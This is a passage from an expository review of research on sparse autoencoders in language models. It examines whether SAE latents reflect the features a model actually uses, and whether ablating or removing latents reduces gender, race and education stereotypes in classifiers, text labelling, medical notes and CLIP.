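So the model uses gender and occupation separately, and subtracts a point if the applicant is a woman. In an SAE with separate latents for gender and occupation, two latents would be active at strength 1 for every applicant, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a "female nurse" latent can represent a female nurse with that latent alone, in the direction (u + v)/√2 and at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours latents for the four combinations of gender and occupation. The table compares the effects of switching off the "female nurse" latent and removing the direction u.

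| Applicant | Original score | "Female nurse" latent off | Direction u removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Male nurse | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Female engineer | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| Male engineer | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Ablating the latent removes female nurses' credit for being nurses along with the penalty for being women, so they end up further behind male nurses than before. It doesn't change female engineers' scores, because the latent is never active for them. Zeroing latents gives women and men in the same occupation equal scores only when all four are zeroed, and then the model can't distinguish nurses from engineers.

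Removing u solves the problem. LEACE would find this direction if it had gender labels and equal numbers of each kind of applicant. The example therefore counts against latents found without labels, but not against every data-based method.

Suppose instead that a later layer contains the unit max(0, G + N − 1), which equals 1 for female nurses and 0 for everyone else, and the model takes points off only when this unit is active. The model now uses the feature "female nurse", although the earlier layer's activations are the same as before. Chughtai and Bushnaq stress in the discussion of their post that we can't determine from an SAE trained on a single layer which of the two cases holds.

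They also grant that SAEs don't always learn combinations. If an input has k active features from each of two families, an SAE with one latent per feature needs 2k active latents, while an SAE with one latent per combination needs k². Separate latents are therefore sparser whenever k is more than 2, but later layers don't necessarily use the sparser description.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a reason to expect separate features more often. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would have to combine "sidewalktree" with another new word, "nosidewalk", and might as well have kept "tree" and "sidewalk". The paper formalizes this in a theorem, which assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, or dictionary, that all combinations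 of K features occur, and that their strengths vary enough. Under these and some technical conditions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active features, and any smaller dictionary sometimes needs at least 2K.

The theorem does not cover the coloured shapes, because no object is both red and blue, and colour and shape always appear at the same fixed strengths. If the strengths varied independently, a single "red square" latent could not record both. So whether a real SAE merges gender with occupation depends on how varied the model's activations are, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

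### What SAEs find in a network that has learned nothing

If latents described what a model has learned to compute, they should look very different in a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia research models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on randomised copies of those models. Some copies kept the trained word embeddings, some had random embeddings too, and some used the weights from before training began. As a control, the trained model received new random noise in place of each word, even when a word was repeated.

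The interpretability scores came from another language model, which wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it. The model then judged, from the description alone, whether the words marked in other examples activated the latent. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for small models.

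A random network still responds to the same word in a consistent way, which is probably enough to produce latents that are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas most latents in random models responded to only one or a few. They therefore claim only that a good interpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has found what a model learned, not that SAEs miss it. A latent with a convincing label such as "female names" may reflect only which words are in the text, not anything the model learned to do with them.

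Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version the directions of the latents stayed at random values throughout training. In another they could move only slightly from their random starting points, and in a third the encoder stayed random. On Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, these crippled SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones:

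| Test | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most for debiasing. If latents close to random directions allow the same edit, then changing one attribute through a set of latents is no evidence that training found the right ones.

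Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. If real activations are similar, an SAE could easily miss a stereotype about a group that the training text seldom mentions.

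### Do two SAEs find the same features?

A model's own features don't depend on who is studying it, so two SAEs that recover those features should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They counted a latent as shared if its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, where 1 means the same direction. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 32,000 latents on a small Pythia model, 42% were shared, and across nine training runs, about 35% of the latents in an SAE appeared in none of the others.

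Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty λ‖a‖₁ agreed more often than TopK SAEs, which instead keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs (a variant of TopK) shared 2.2%, 16.9% and 28.9% of their latents with the reference, and SAEs with the sparsity penalty shared 28.4%, 41.1% and 47.3%. As training data increased, scores on several standard tests approached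 the reference's long before the latents did, especially scores for how well the model still predicted text when it ran on reconstructed activations. An SAE can therefore score well on these tests even though many of its latents would be different if it were trained on more data.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that the disagreement concerns only latents that hardly matter. They trained 96 SAEs on OpenAI's early model GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents reappeared in nearly all runs or in almost none. Switching off the unstable latents did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable latents also responded more to word fragments and punctuation, while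 stable ones responded more to phrases and meanings.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, seem to report the opposite. They ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text when each one was ablated. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The cause is that a few entries in the activations are enormous, so that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2. A TopK SAE can build this direction in many ways. To reconstruct the activation (10, 0), for example, it can use one latent in the direction (1, 0) at strength 10. It can also use two latents in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25:

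6.25 · (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 · (0.8, −0.6) = (10, 0)

The second entries of the two latents cancel. Ablating one latent leaves (5, −3.75), and the −3.75 is a signal that was never in the model. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that this broken cancellation accounted for 88–100% of the damage from ablating the top latents. A large effect under ablation can come from how the SAE happened to split up an activation.

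Latents of this kind make up only about 1% of an SAE, which probably explains why Gerasimov and colleagues, who sampled latents at random, saw so few of them. To fix the problem, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding latents that point partly along this direction from the ranking worked about as well. Across all latents, however, only 44–68% had a match even after the fix. The two Gemma 2 models they tested did not have the problem.

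Peng and colleagues offer the most optimistic evidence. Their theory predicts that small SAEs find the most common features and larger ones add rarer features. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on five different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for directions found by PCA. It is an open question whether these results carry over to the activations inside a model that predicts words.

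Even if SAEs from different training runs agreed more, the features they shared might not be ones the model uses. In the job applicant example, the sparsity penalty would push every SAE towards the same four combinations, even though the model uses gender and occupation separately. Every run can also find a pattern in the data that the model doesn't use.

### Training the SAE on the model's output

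An obvious remedy is to let the model's behaviour influence which latents the SAE learns. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had already tried this before Chughtai and Bushnaq wrote their post. Instead of learning to match the activation, their end-to-end SAE puts its reconstruction back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and learns to keep the final probabilities the same. Training minimises

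KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖a‖₁

Here y is the original model's probabilities for the next word, ŷ is its probabilities when it runs on the reconstruction, and KL measures how far apart they are. The rest is the usual sparsity penalty, with φ in place of λ.

Running a model on activations reconstructed by an SAE makes its predictions somewhat worse. On GPT-2, end-to-end SAEs increased prediction loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents. When the two kinds increased loss by similar amounts, the ordinary SAE used about 69 active latents per word and the end-to-end one about 28. Ordinary SAEs evidently use much of their capacity to represent patterns in the activations that have little effect on the model's predictions.

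But when an SAE preserves the model's output, the later layers may still compute that output differently. End-to-end SAEs changed the activations in later layers much more than ordinary SAEs did, and two training runs found quite different latents. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that penalises differences from the original activations in all later layers. This version needed about 37 active latents, kept the later activations close to the original, and learned similar latents in different runs. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

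In the job applicant example, this remedy would help if the score were just 3N, because gender would then make no difference to the output and the SAE could leave it out. With the biased score 3N − G, the SAE would need only two latents, one for high-scoring applicants and one for low-scoring ones. These would reproduce every score exactly but hide gender's effect on them. If the model also had to write each applicant a letter with the right pronoun and job title, the SAE would have to keep both gender and occupation. But latents for each combination of gender and occupation would reproduce the output as well as separate latents for the two, and the sparsity penalty would again favour the combinations. Chughtai and Bushnaq likewise doubt that any published method of this kind, in its basic form, handles all their cases.

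### How much does it matter which features the model uses?

Readers of the post agreed with much of it but thought its title went too far. One wrote that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they contain everything the model needs for its prediction. Others argued that in the cases of the curve and the coloured shapes, the SAE has found the right features but divided them at a different level of detail. The applicant example partly supports this. The two female latents contribute 2 and −4 to the score, an average of −1, and the two male latents contribute 4 and −2, an average of 1. These averages equal the effect of gender in the model's formula. The result of Gerasimov and colleagues also fits this view. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run.

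Chughtai and Bushnaq reply that one could defend raw neurons in the same way, since neurons record the activation with no error and every feature of the model is some combination of them. They argue that the whole task is to work out which combinations the model uses, and that anyone who consults the later layers to do this has accepted their point. The reader they were answering still held that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a great advance on looking at neurons, even without knowing how the model divides them up, and that describing the same computation at several levels can be useful. But that reader doubted whether SAEs achieve this much.

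Which side is right depends on what the latents are for. A "female nurse" latent is enough to show that a model's activations encode gender, so someone who only wants to monitor that may not care how specific the latent is. But if the goal is to switch gender off, the latent's specificity determines whether the intervention works.

Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that intervening on a latent gives some evidence of whether it matters to the output, but not of whether it is the model's own feature or just points in a similar direction. Ablating "female nurse" changes the score by two points, so the latent has an indirect effect even though the model never reads that combination. The results on partly random SAEs and on broken cancellation suggest that this caution also applies to real models.

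The authors agree that their argument is not conclusive, and say this is why the title includes "may be". They suggest guessing in advance how a model's computations are structured, using activations or gradients from several layers at once, or splitting up the weights directly, which is now called parameter decomposition.

One commenter objected that we can't tell from weights alone whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe. We also need to know what A and B are, because the same weights could be harmless on one kind of data and harmful on another. In the formula 3N − G, the weights show that the model subtracts G, but we need the applicants' data to learn that G stands for gender.

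## Does switching off sparse autoencoder features remove a bias?

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents for a single layer, so researchers who want to remove a bias this way must first choose which to switch off. They pick either latents whose activity correlates with a group or latents that affect the model's answer. In some experiments, this choice determined whether the bias shrank or grew.

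### Choosing latents by correlation or by attribution

To choose latents by correlation, Shan and Mueller run a model on many prompts for sorting names or professions into groups. They then compute the Pearson correlation between each latent's activity and a label that equals 1 when the model picks a given group and 0 otherwise. A latent that is active for every name the model classifies as female and inactive for the rest scores close to 1, but it may contribute nothing to the model's answer.

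Attribution estimates a latent's indirect effect. Let m be the output of interest, such as the log probability of "she", and let f be the strength of the latent. The simplest estimate multiplies the strength by the gradient:

IE(f) ≈ f · ∂m/∂f

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the latent's strength falls to zero. Suppose a latent raises the log probability of "she" by an amount equal to its strength, up to a maximum of 2, and is active at strength 5. Zeroing it would lower the log probability by 2. But the effect has levelled off at strength 5, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0.

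Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the slope at N points between zero and the latent's actual strength:

IE(f) ≈ f · (average of ∂m/∂f at 0, f/N, 2f/N, …, (N − 1)f/N)

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first two fifths of the way and 0 after that. With many points, the average slope is 0.4, so the estimate is 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is correct. Marks and colleagues use ten points. They found that the simple estimate was accurate for most latents but too low near the start of the model, where integrated gradients did much better. Integrated gradients requires more computation, which grows with the number of points and layers.

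A gradient with respect to a latent exists only if the latent takes part in the model's computation, and normally it doesn't, since the SAE is a separate network. Marks and colleagues therefore replace each activation x with its SAE reconstruction plus the error term. The sum equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same, but the latents are now part of the calculation. The chain rule then gives

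∂m/∂f = d · ∇m

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and ∇m is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Attribution over SAE latents combines the two families of methods, because d comes from the statistics of the activations and ∇m depends on the computation in the later layers. Attribution can rank the directions the SAE has learned, but it can't find better ones.

This matters if the latents are features of the activations and not of the model. In the earlier example of the nursing job, attribution would measure the effect of each of the four latents exactly, but a perfect ranking doesn't help because none of them isolates gender. Correlation doesn't help either, because with equal numbers of each kind of applicant, every latent's correlation with gender is about 0.58 or −0.58.

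In real models, the layer where information is easiest to read can differ from the layer where activations most influence the output. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, the grandson is struggling with the app, and the model has to identify who was uncomfortable with the phone. Linear probes were best at telling stereotyped answers from correct ones in the middle layers. Attribution was highest at the last layer, 36–53% of the model's depth after the probes' peak. A late peak is partly expected, because the model computes its answer directly from the last layer's activations. Still, a search for latents in the layers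 where probes do best would miss the layer where the output is most sensitive.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues then selected latents that responded differently to the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and the other answer ("grandson"), and switched them off one at a time on a separate benchmark. This lowered the measured bias for some latents and raised it for others. Only 6–18% of the latents had consistent effects across languages, and none had consistent effects across social categories such as age, disability and gender. A latent's link to a stereotype therefore did not predict whether switching it off would lower or raise the bias.

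### Removing gender from a classifier of biographies

Marks and colleagues combine attribution with human judgement in SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, the collection of labelled biographies that Belrose and colleagues also used to test LEACE. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit the labels by learning either gender or profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

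SHIFT works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations, and use attribution to find the SAE latents that matter most to its predictions.
2. Have a person look at each of these latents, at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, using activations from the model with those latents switched off.

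On Pythia 70M, attribution picked out 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Some of the 55 promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. On Gemma 2 2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. The tables show percent accuracy on the balanced test set. The gender column shows what the classifier's accuracy would be if "nurse" meant "woman" and "professor" meant "man", so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50. The last column shows accuracy for the worst-scoring of the four groups.

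| Pythia 70M | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

| Gemma 2 2B | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
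| Random latents ablated | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The profession and gender scores let us calculate how accurate the classifier was for people who fit the stereotype and for people who didn't. The original Pythia classifier was right about roughly 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, the figures were about 95% and 91%.

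The retraining result is the most impressive because the biographies used were the same biased ones, so a classifier that relied on gender could again have scored perfectly. The retrained classifier learned to recognise the profession instead. On Gemma, switching off the latents also damaged the classifier, leaving one group at only 50% accuracy, and retraining repaired the damage without bringing the bias back. These results concern what the classifier uses, and a new probe trained on gender labels might still detect gender in the same activations.

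Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then used the labels of the balanced set, which SHIFT doesn't have, to find the 55 neurons in Pythia most responsible for the gender signal. Ablating these neurons raised worst-group accuracy to only 41.5%, because they also helped to recognise professions. Ablating 55 latents chosen with the same labels gave 62.9%, less than when a person chose the latents.

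### Was the test too easy?

Other researchers later reran the Pythia experiment and argued that it says little about SAEs. Of the 55 latents, ten came from an SAE trained on the word embeddings, where each word is still on its own and no layer has combined it with its context. These ten did most of the work:

| Latents ablated, without retraining | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
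| The 10 embedding latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The 45 others | 84 | 58.5 |

If switching off latents that respond to particular words is enough to remove the bias, deleting those words should work too. The critics removed pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary linear classifier on the rest. It reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With another model, they trained a classifier on only the average of each biography's word embeddings. It reached 92.7%, so a language model is hardly necessary for this task.

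The comparison with deletion is not entirely fair to SHIFT. The critics got their best result from layer 1 of Pythia. On layer 4, which the original experiment used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT and retraining. Deletion also requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows which unintended signal a classifier has picked up. But this experiment is a weak test of that ability, because anyone who reads a few of the training biographies will notice that all the nurses are women.

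The critics blamed the dataset, not the method. They suggested trying SHIFT where the unwanted signal doesn't depend on individual words, for instance on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training and may reward flattery. *SteerRM* (2026) takes a step in this direction by generating pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finding the latents that respond to the format, and suppressing them while the reward model runs, with no retraining. But formatting is a surface property of a text, and is probably easier to separate from quality than flattery is.

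### Stereotypes about professions

In Bias in Bios, the researchers wanted the classifier to ignore gender. A language model often needs to recognise gender or race, so Shan and Mueller tested whether ablation could reduce stereotypes and leave that ability intact. They gave the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each one. For a list of names, the labels were "Male" and "Female", or "Black", "White", "Asian" and "Hispanic". There were 400 names with known labels, including 50 names for each combination of race and gender. The model labelled 87.3% of the names correctly for gender and 94.9% for race.

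The same prompts with 41 professions, such as nurse, carpenter and CEO, reveal stereotypes, because a profession has no gender or race. A further set of prompts asked what level of education each profession has. To measure bias, the researchers counted how often the model gave a profession each label c and compared these shares, P(c), with a target, R(c), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

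KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) · log(P(c)/R(c))

The divergence is 0 if the shares match the target and grows as they move apart. For gender, the target is half and half, so if the model labels nurses "Female" every time, the divergence is 1 · log(1/0.5) = log 2, the maximum for two labels. For race, the target is a quarter for each label. For education, it is the distribution in US labour statistics.

For each layer, the researchers took the 100 latents with the strongest correlation and the 100 with the strongest attribution, computed with integrated gradients. They also tried the latents that appear on both lists, and those that appear only on the attribution list. In the table, the race and gender latents come from the prompts about names, and the education latents come from the prompts about education. Bias is the average KL divergence over the professions.

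| Bias | Latents chosen by | Accuracy on names | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race | Correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race | Both | 94.9% → 95.1% | +96.0% |
| Gender | Attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Gender | Correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | −4.4% |
| Gender | Both | 87.3% → 87.5% | +0.3% |
| Education | Attribution | not applicable | +75.5% |
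| Education | Correlation | not applicable | −30.7% |
| Education | Both | not applicable | −5.4% |

Switching off only the latents unique to the attribution list gave much the same results as switching off the whole list, so the latents it shared with the correlation list contributed little to its success.

For race, attribution was clearly a better way to choose latents than correlation. Correlation did worst with latents from the prompts about race and professions. Ablating those made the model worse at recognising race, lowering its accuracy on names from 94.9% to 81.1%, and still raised the bias by 11.1%. Shan and Mueller conclude that debiasing should target what leads to biased answers, not everything that encodes the group. They also conclude that stereotypes and the recognition of names rely on separate mechanisms. Veloso and Schütze, who ablated neurons, instead found stereotypical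 and factual gender entangled.

The effects varied widely between professions, which the averages don't show. Ablating the attribution latents for race sharply reduced bias for sheriffs, engineers and cashiers but increased it for janitors, carpenters and counsellors. For gender, the divergence stayed exactly the same for almost every profession, but it fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors. Averaged over 41 professions, these three drops account for 0.041 of the reported 0.042 improvement, so the 6.1% reduction in gender bias comes almost entirely from a change in how the model labels these three professions.

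### Why the same method made education worse

Ablating the attribution latents for education led to what Shan and Mueller call prior collapse, in which the model defaulted to the most common answer, "Bachelor", whatever the profession. Before the ablation, it answered "Bachelor" for teachers 75% of the time and "Master" 25% of the time. Afterwards it always answered "Bachelor". For counsellors, its answers went from 75% "Master" to 86% "Bachelor" and 14% "High school". Shan and Mueller think that attribution had found the latents that connect a profession with its usual level of education, and that without them the model could use only its general prior.

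Ablating the correlation latents spread the answers out instead, which brought them closer to the labour statistics on average. But a lower average divergence doesn't mean that the model has better information about professions, and some individual answers look worse. The model had labelled lawyers "Doctoral" every time. After the ablation, it chose "Doctoral" 43% of the time and "Master" and "Bachelor" 29% each, although practising law in the United States normally requires a professional degree beyond a bachelor's. It also began to give 12% of teachers only a high school education.

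Part of the contrast between race and education may come from the targets. For race and gender, the target is the same for all 41 professions, so a model could get a perfect score by losing its knowledge of the professions and spreading its answers evenly. For education, the target depends on the profession, so losing that knowledge would lower the score. An ablation that only weakened the model's knowledge of professions could therefore look like debiasing for race and gender but like damage for education. This wouldn't always happen, because a model without that knowledge might instead settle on a single label, as this one did with "Bachelor". Still, Shan and Mueller conclude that race and education bias work differently inside the model, and the results don't show that.

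Using an even split as the target is also a choice about what fairness means. Most nurses in the United States are women, so if the target for gender came from labour statistics, as it does for education, a model that labelled half of all nurses male would count as biased. An even split between four racial groups matches neither the US workforce nor the US population. There are still good reasons to want an even split, since the prompt gives no information about any particular nurse and a model that repeats the statistics may help to perpetuate them. But the figure of 34.2% measures progress towards an even split, and a different target could have changed its size or even its sign.

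### What else the ablations changed

The latents with the highest attribution for names had little to do with names, and instead responded to dates and numbers, programming syntax, and scientific or technical writing. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and connects competence with particular groups. A simpler explanation may be that the prompts require a rigid list with a dash between each word and its label, and latents for code and numbers help the model keep to that format. Attribution would then rank these latents highly because they make any label more likely in that position.

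When the researchers reversed the format and asked for the label before the word, every way of choosing latents increased racial bias and lowered accuracy on names, even attribution, which had previously reduced racial bias. Gender bias still fell, but so did accuracy on names. The researchers conclude that the latents are partly specific to the task's format. A company that tested the ablation with only one prompt format before applying it could make its model more biased without noticing.

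Ablation can also make the output less fluent. Veloso and Schütze point out that setting parts of a model to zero, or to their average, can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. Shan and Mueller consider zero a more natural value for a latent than for a neuron. Even so, ablating the attribution latents raised the output's perplexity by 30% on average, where perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Ablating the correlation latents raised it by 4%. The best result for race came with an increase of only 3.4%, while ablating the attribution latents for gender and professions raised perplexity by 70.5% and reduced gender bias by only 3.5%.

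Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary sentences. Winogender is a set of 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the occupation's gender stereotype. Ablating attribution latents raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, and accuracy on the full set from 78.5% to 81.4%. The artificial format of the lists can't explain these gains, so they are good evidence that the ablation reduced the model's reliance on stereotypes. But ablating correlation latents reached 78.6% on the same 240 sentences, a difference of two or three sentences, so the method of choosing latents hardly mattered here.

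The effects also differed between models. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, switching off latents chosen by attribution cut gender bias by about 24%, four times as much as on the larger model, but cut racial bias by only 2.5–3.9%. The small model labelled the race of names correctly only 61.8% of the time, so its results for race are hard to interpret. Every method of choosing latents made its education bias slightly worse.

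### Race in medical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested SAEs in medicine, where biased decisions can do serious harm. They used hospital records and the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained a probe to predict from the latents whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive latent responded to phrases like "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, imprisonment and gunshot wounds.

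The researchers then amplified this latent while the model judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a latent for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models also had to explain their answers, and none gave race as a reason, so someone reading only the explanations would have missed the association that the latent revealed.

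Switching the latent off worked well in a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black:

| Condition | Unchanged model | Prompt against stereotypes | Latent switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then tested more realistic tasks, in which a model either read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or read a case and decided whether to give pain medication. Each text came in two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The researchers subtracted the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes" and compared the results for the two versions. The average gap was statistically significant in all five combinations of model and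 task.

This time they switched off every latent they could connect with race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap did not change in three of the five cases. It shrank by 0.05 (from 0.51) for uterine fibroids and by 0.03 (from 0.18) for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Repeating the ablation in five layers at once didn't help. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four cases, though in the cocaine task it over-corrected and biased the model against white patients.

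The researchers had reason to expect this from attribution, which put the race latents' largest indirect effect on the clinical answers at about 0.07. They had found these latents through a probe and through descriptions of what activated them. The latents were good at indicating race and could change the output when amplified, but the model relied on them very little in these tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in detailed notes, race is spread over many latents and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing race would also remove some clinical information, and someone would have to decide for every clinical latent whether it was really a proxy for race.

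They wanted the model's answer for a particular patient to stay the same when only the stated race changed. They did not want it to give Black and white patients the same answers on average, a standard called demographic parity, because some conditions are more common in one group and a model that has to equalise its answers may ignore relevant symptoms. By their standard, the table of invented patients is weak evidence, since it doesn't show what the right share of Black patients would be. The comparison of identical notes is much stronger evidence, and switching off latents achieved least on that test.

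### Do interpretable latents work better?

SHIFT depends on a person understanding what each latent does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more understandable latents are also more useful for controlling a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For interpretability, they used the same kind of score as Heap and colleagues, based on a language model's descriptions of the latents. For usefulness, the researchers amplified a latent by adding its direction to the activation,

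x_steered = x + α · s · d

where d is the latent's direction, s its usual scale and α the strength of the intervention. Another language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which stays low if any one of them is low.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steered better, minus the share in which it steered worse. It was about 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in roughly 65% of pairs and worse in 35%. The link was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per word, and there was no clear link among those with several hundred.

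They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised the steering score by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but among the selected latents the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. The experiment tested only amplifying a concept, and a latent that is good for adding cake to a conversation may not be good for removing a stereotype from one. The result still suggests a risk for SHIFT, because the latents that a person can confidently label as about gender may not be the ones that most affect the output.

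Zeroing a latent also may not be the best way to use it. A latent has two directions, one in the encoder, which determines what activates it, and one in the decoder, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Zeroing subtracts the decoder direction. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, work with the encoder instead. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used images with gender labels to select the 16 latents whose activity differed most between women and men. They then trained a small classifier to predict gender from these latents, added up the 16 encoder directions using the classifier's weights, and removed the resulting single direction v from every activation:

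x − (v·x / v·v) · v

The weights matter because the latents mix gender with other things. Like the latent for female nurses in the earlier example, one might respond to "human and female" and another to "human and male". Giving them opposite weights cancels "human" and leaves the difference between the genders. The table shows results on photographs of celebrities. Bias is the KL divergence between the proportions of women and men in the images CLIP retrieves and the proportions in the whole collection. The last column shows how well a classifier recognises hair colour in the group where it does worst, and guessing would score 0.5.

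| Method, with the same 16 latents | Bias | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zeroing the latents | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Removing all 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Removing the combined direction v | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Zeroing the latents almost destroyed the ability to recognise hair colour in that group. Removing v preserved that ability but left more than two thirds of the original bias. Bărbălau and colleagues report that their method is up to 3.2 times better than the usual way of using SAEs, but they compared it with zeroing latents chosen by a linear probe, which raised the bias to 0.260, more than double its original level.

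The direction v is a linear gender direction learned from labels, as in concept erasure, but it must be a combination of 16 encoder directions. This restriction seems to help, since removing an ordinary direction learned from the same labelled images raised the bias to 0.146. The researchers think the restriction stops the classifier from exploiting accidental patterns in the images. Their method changes only CLIP's final output, so there are no later layers that might rebuild what it removed. They suggest that the method could also work for models that generate text, but they tested it only on images.

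## How are the parts of a model that produce a biased answer traced?

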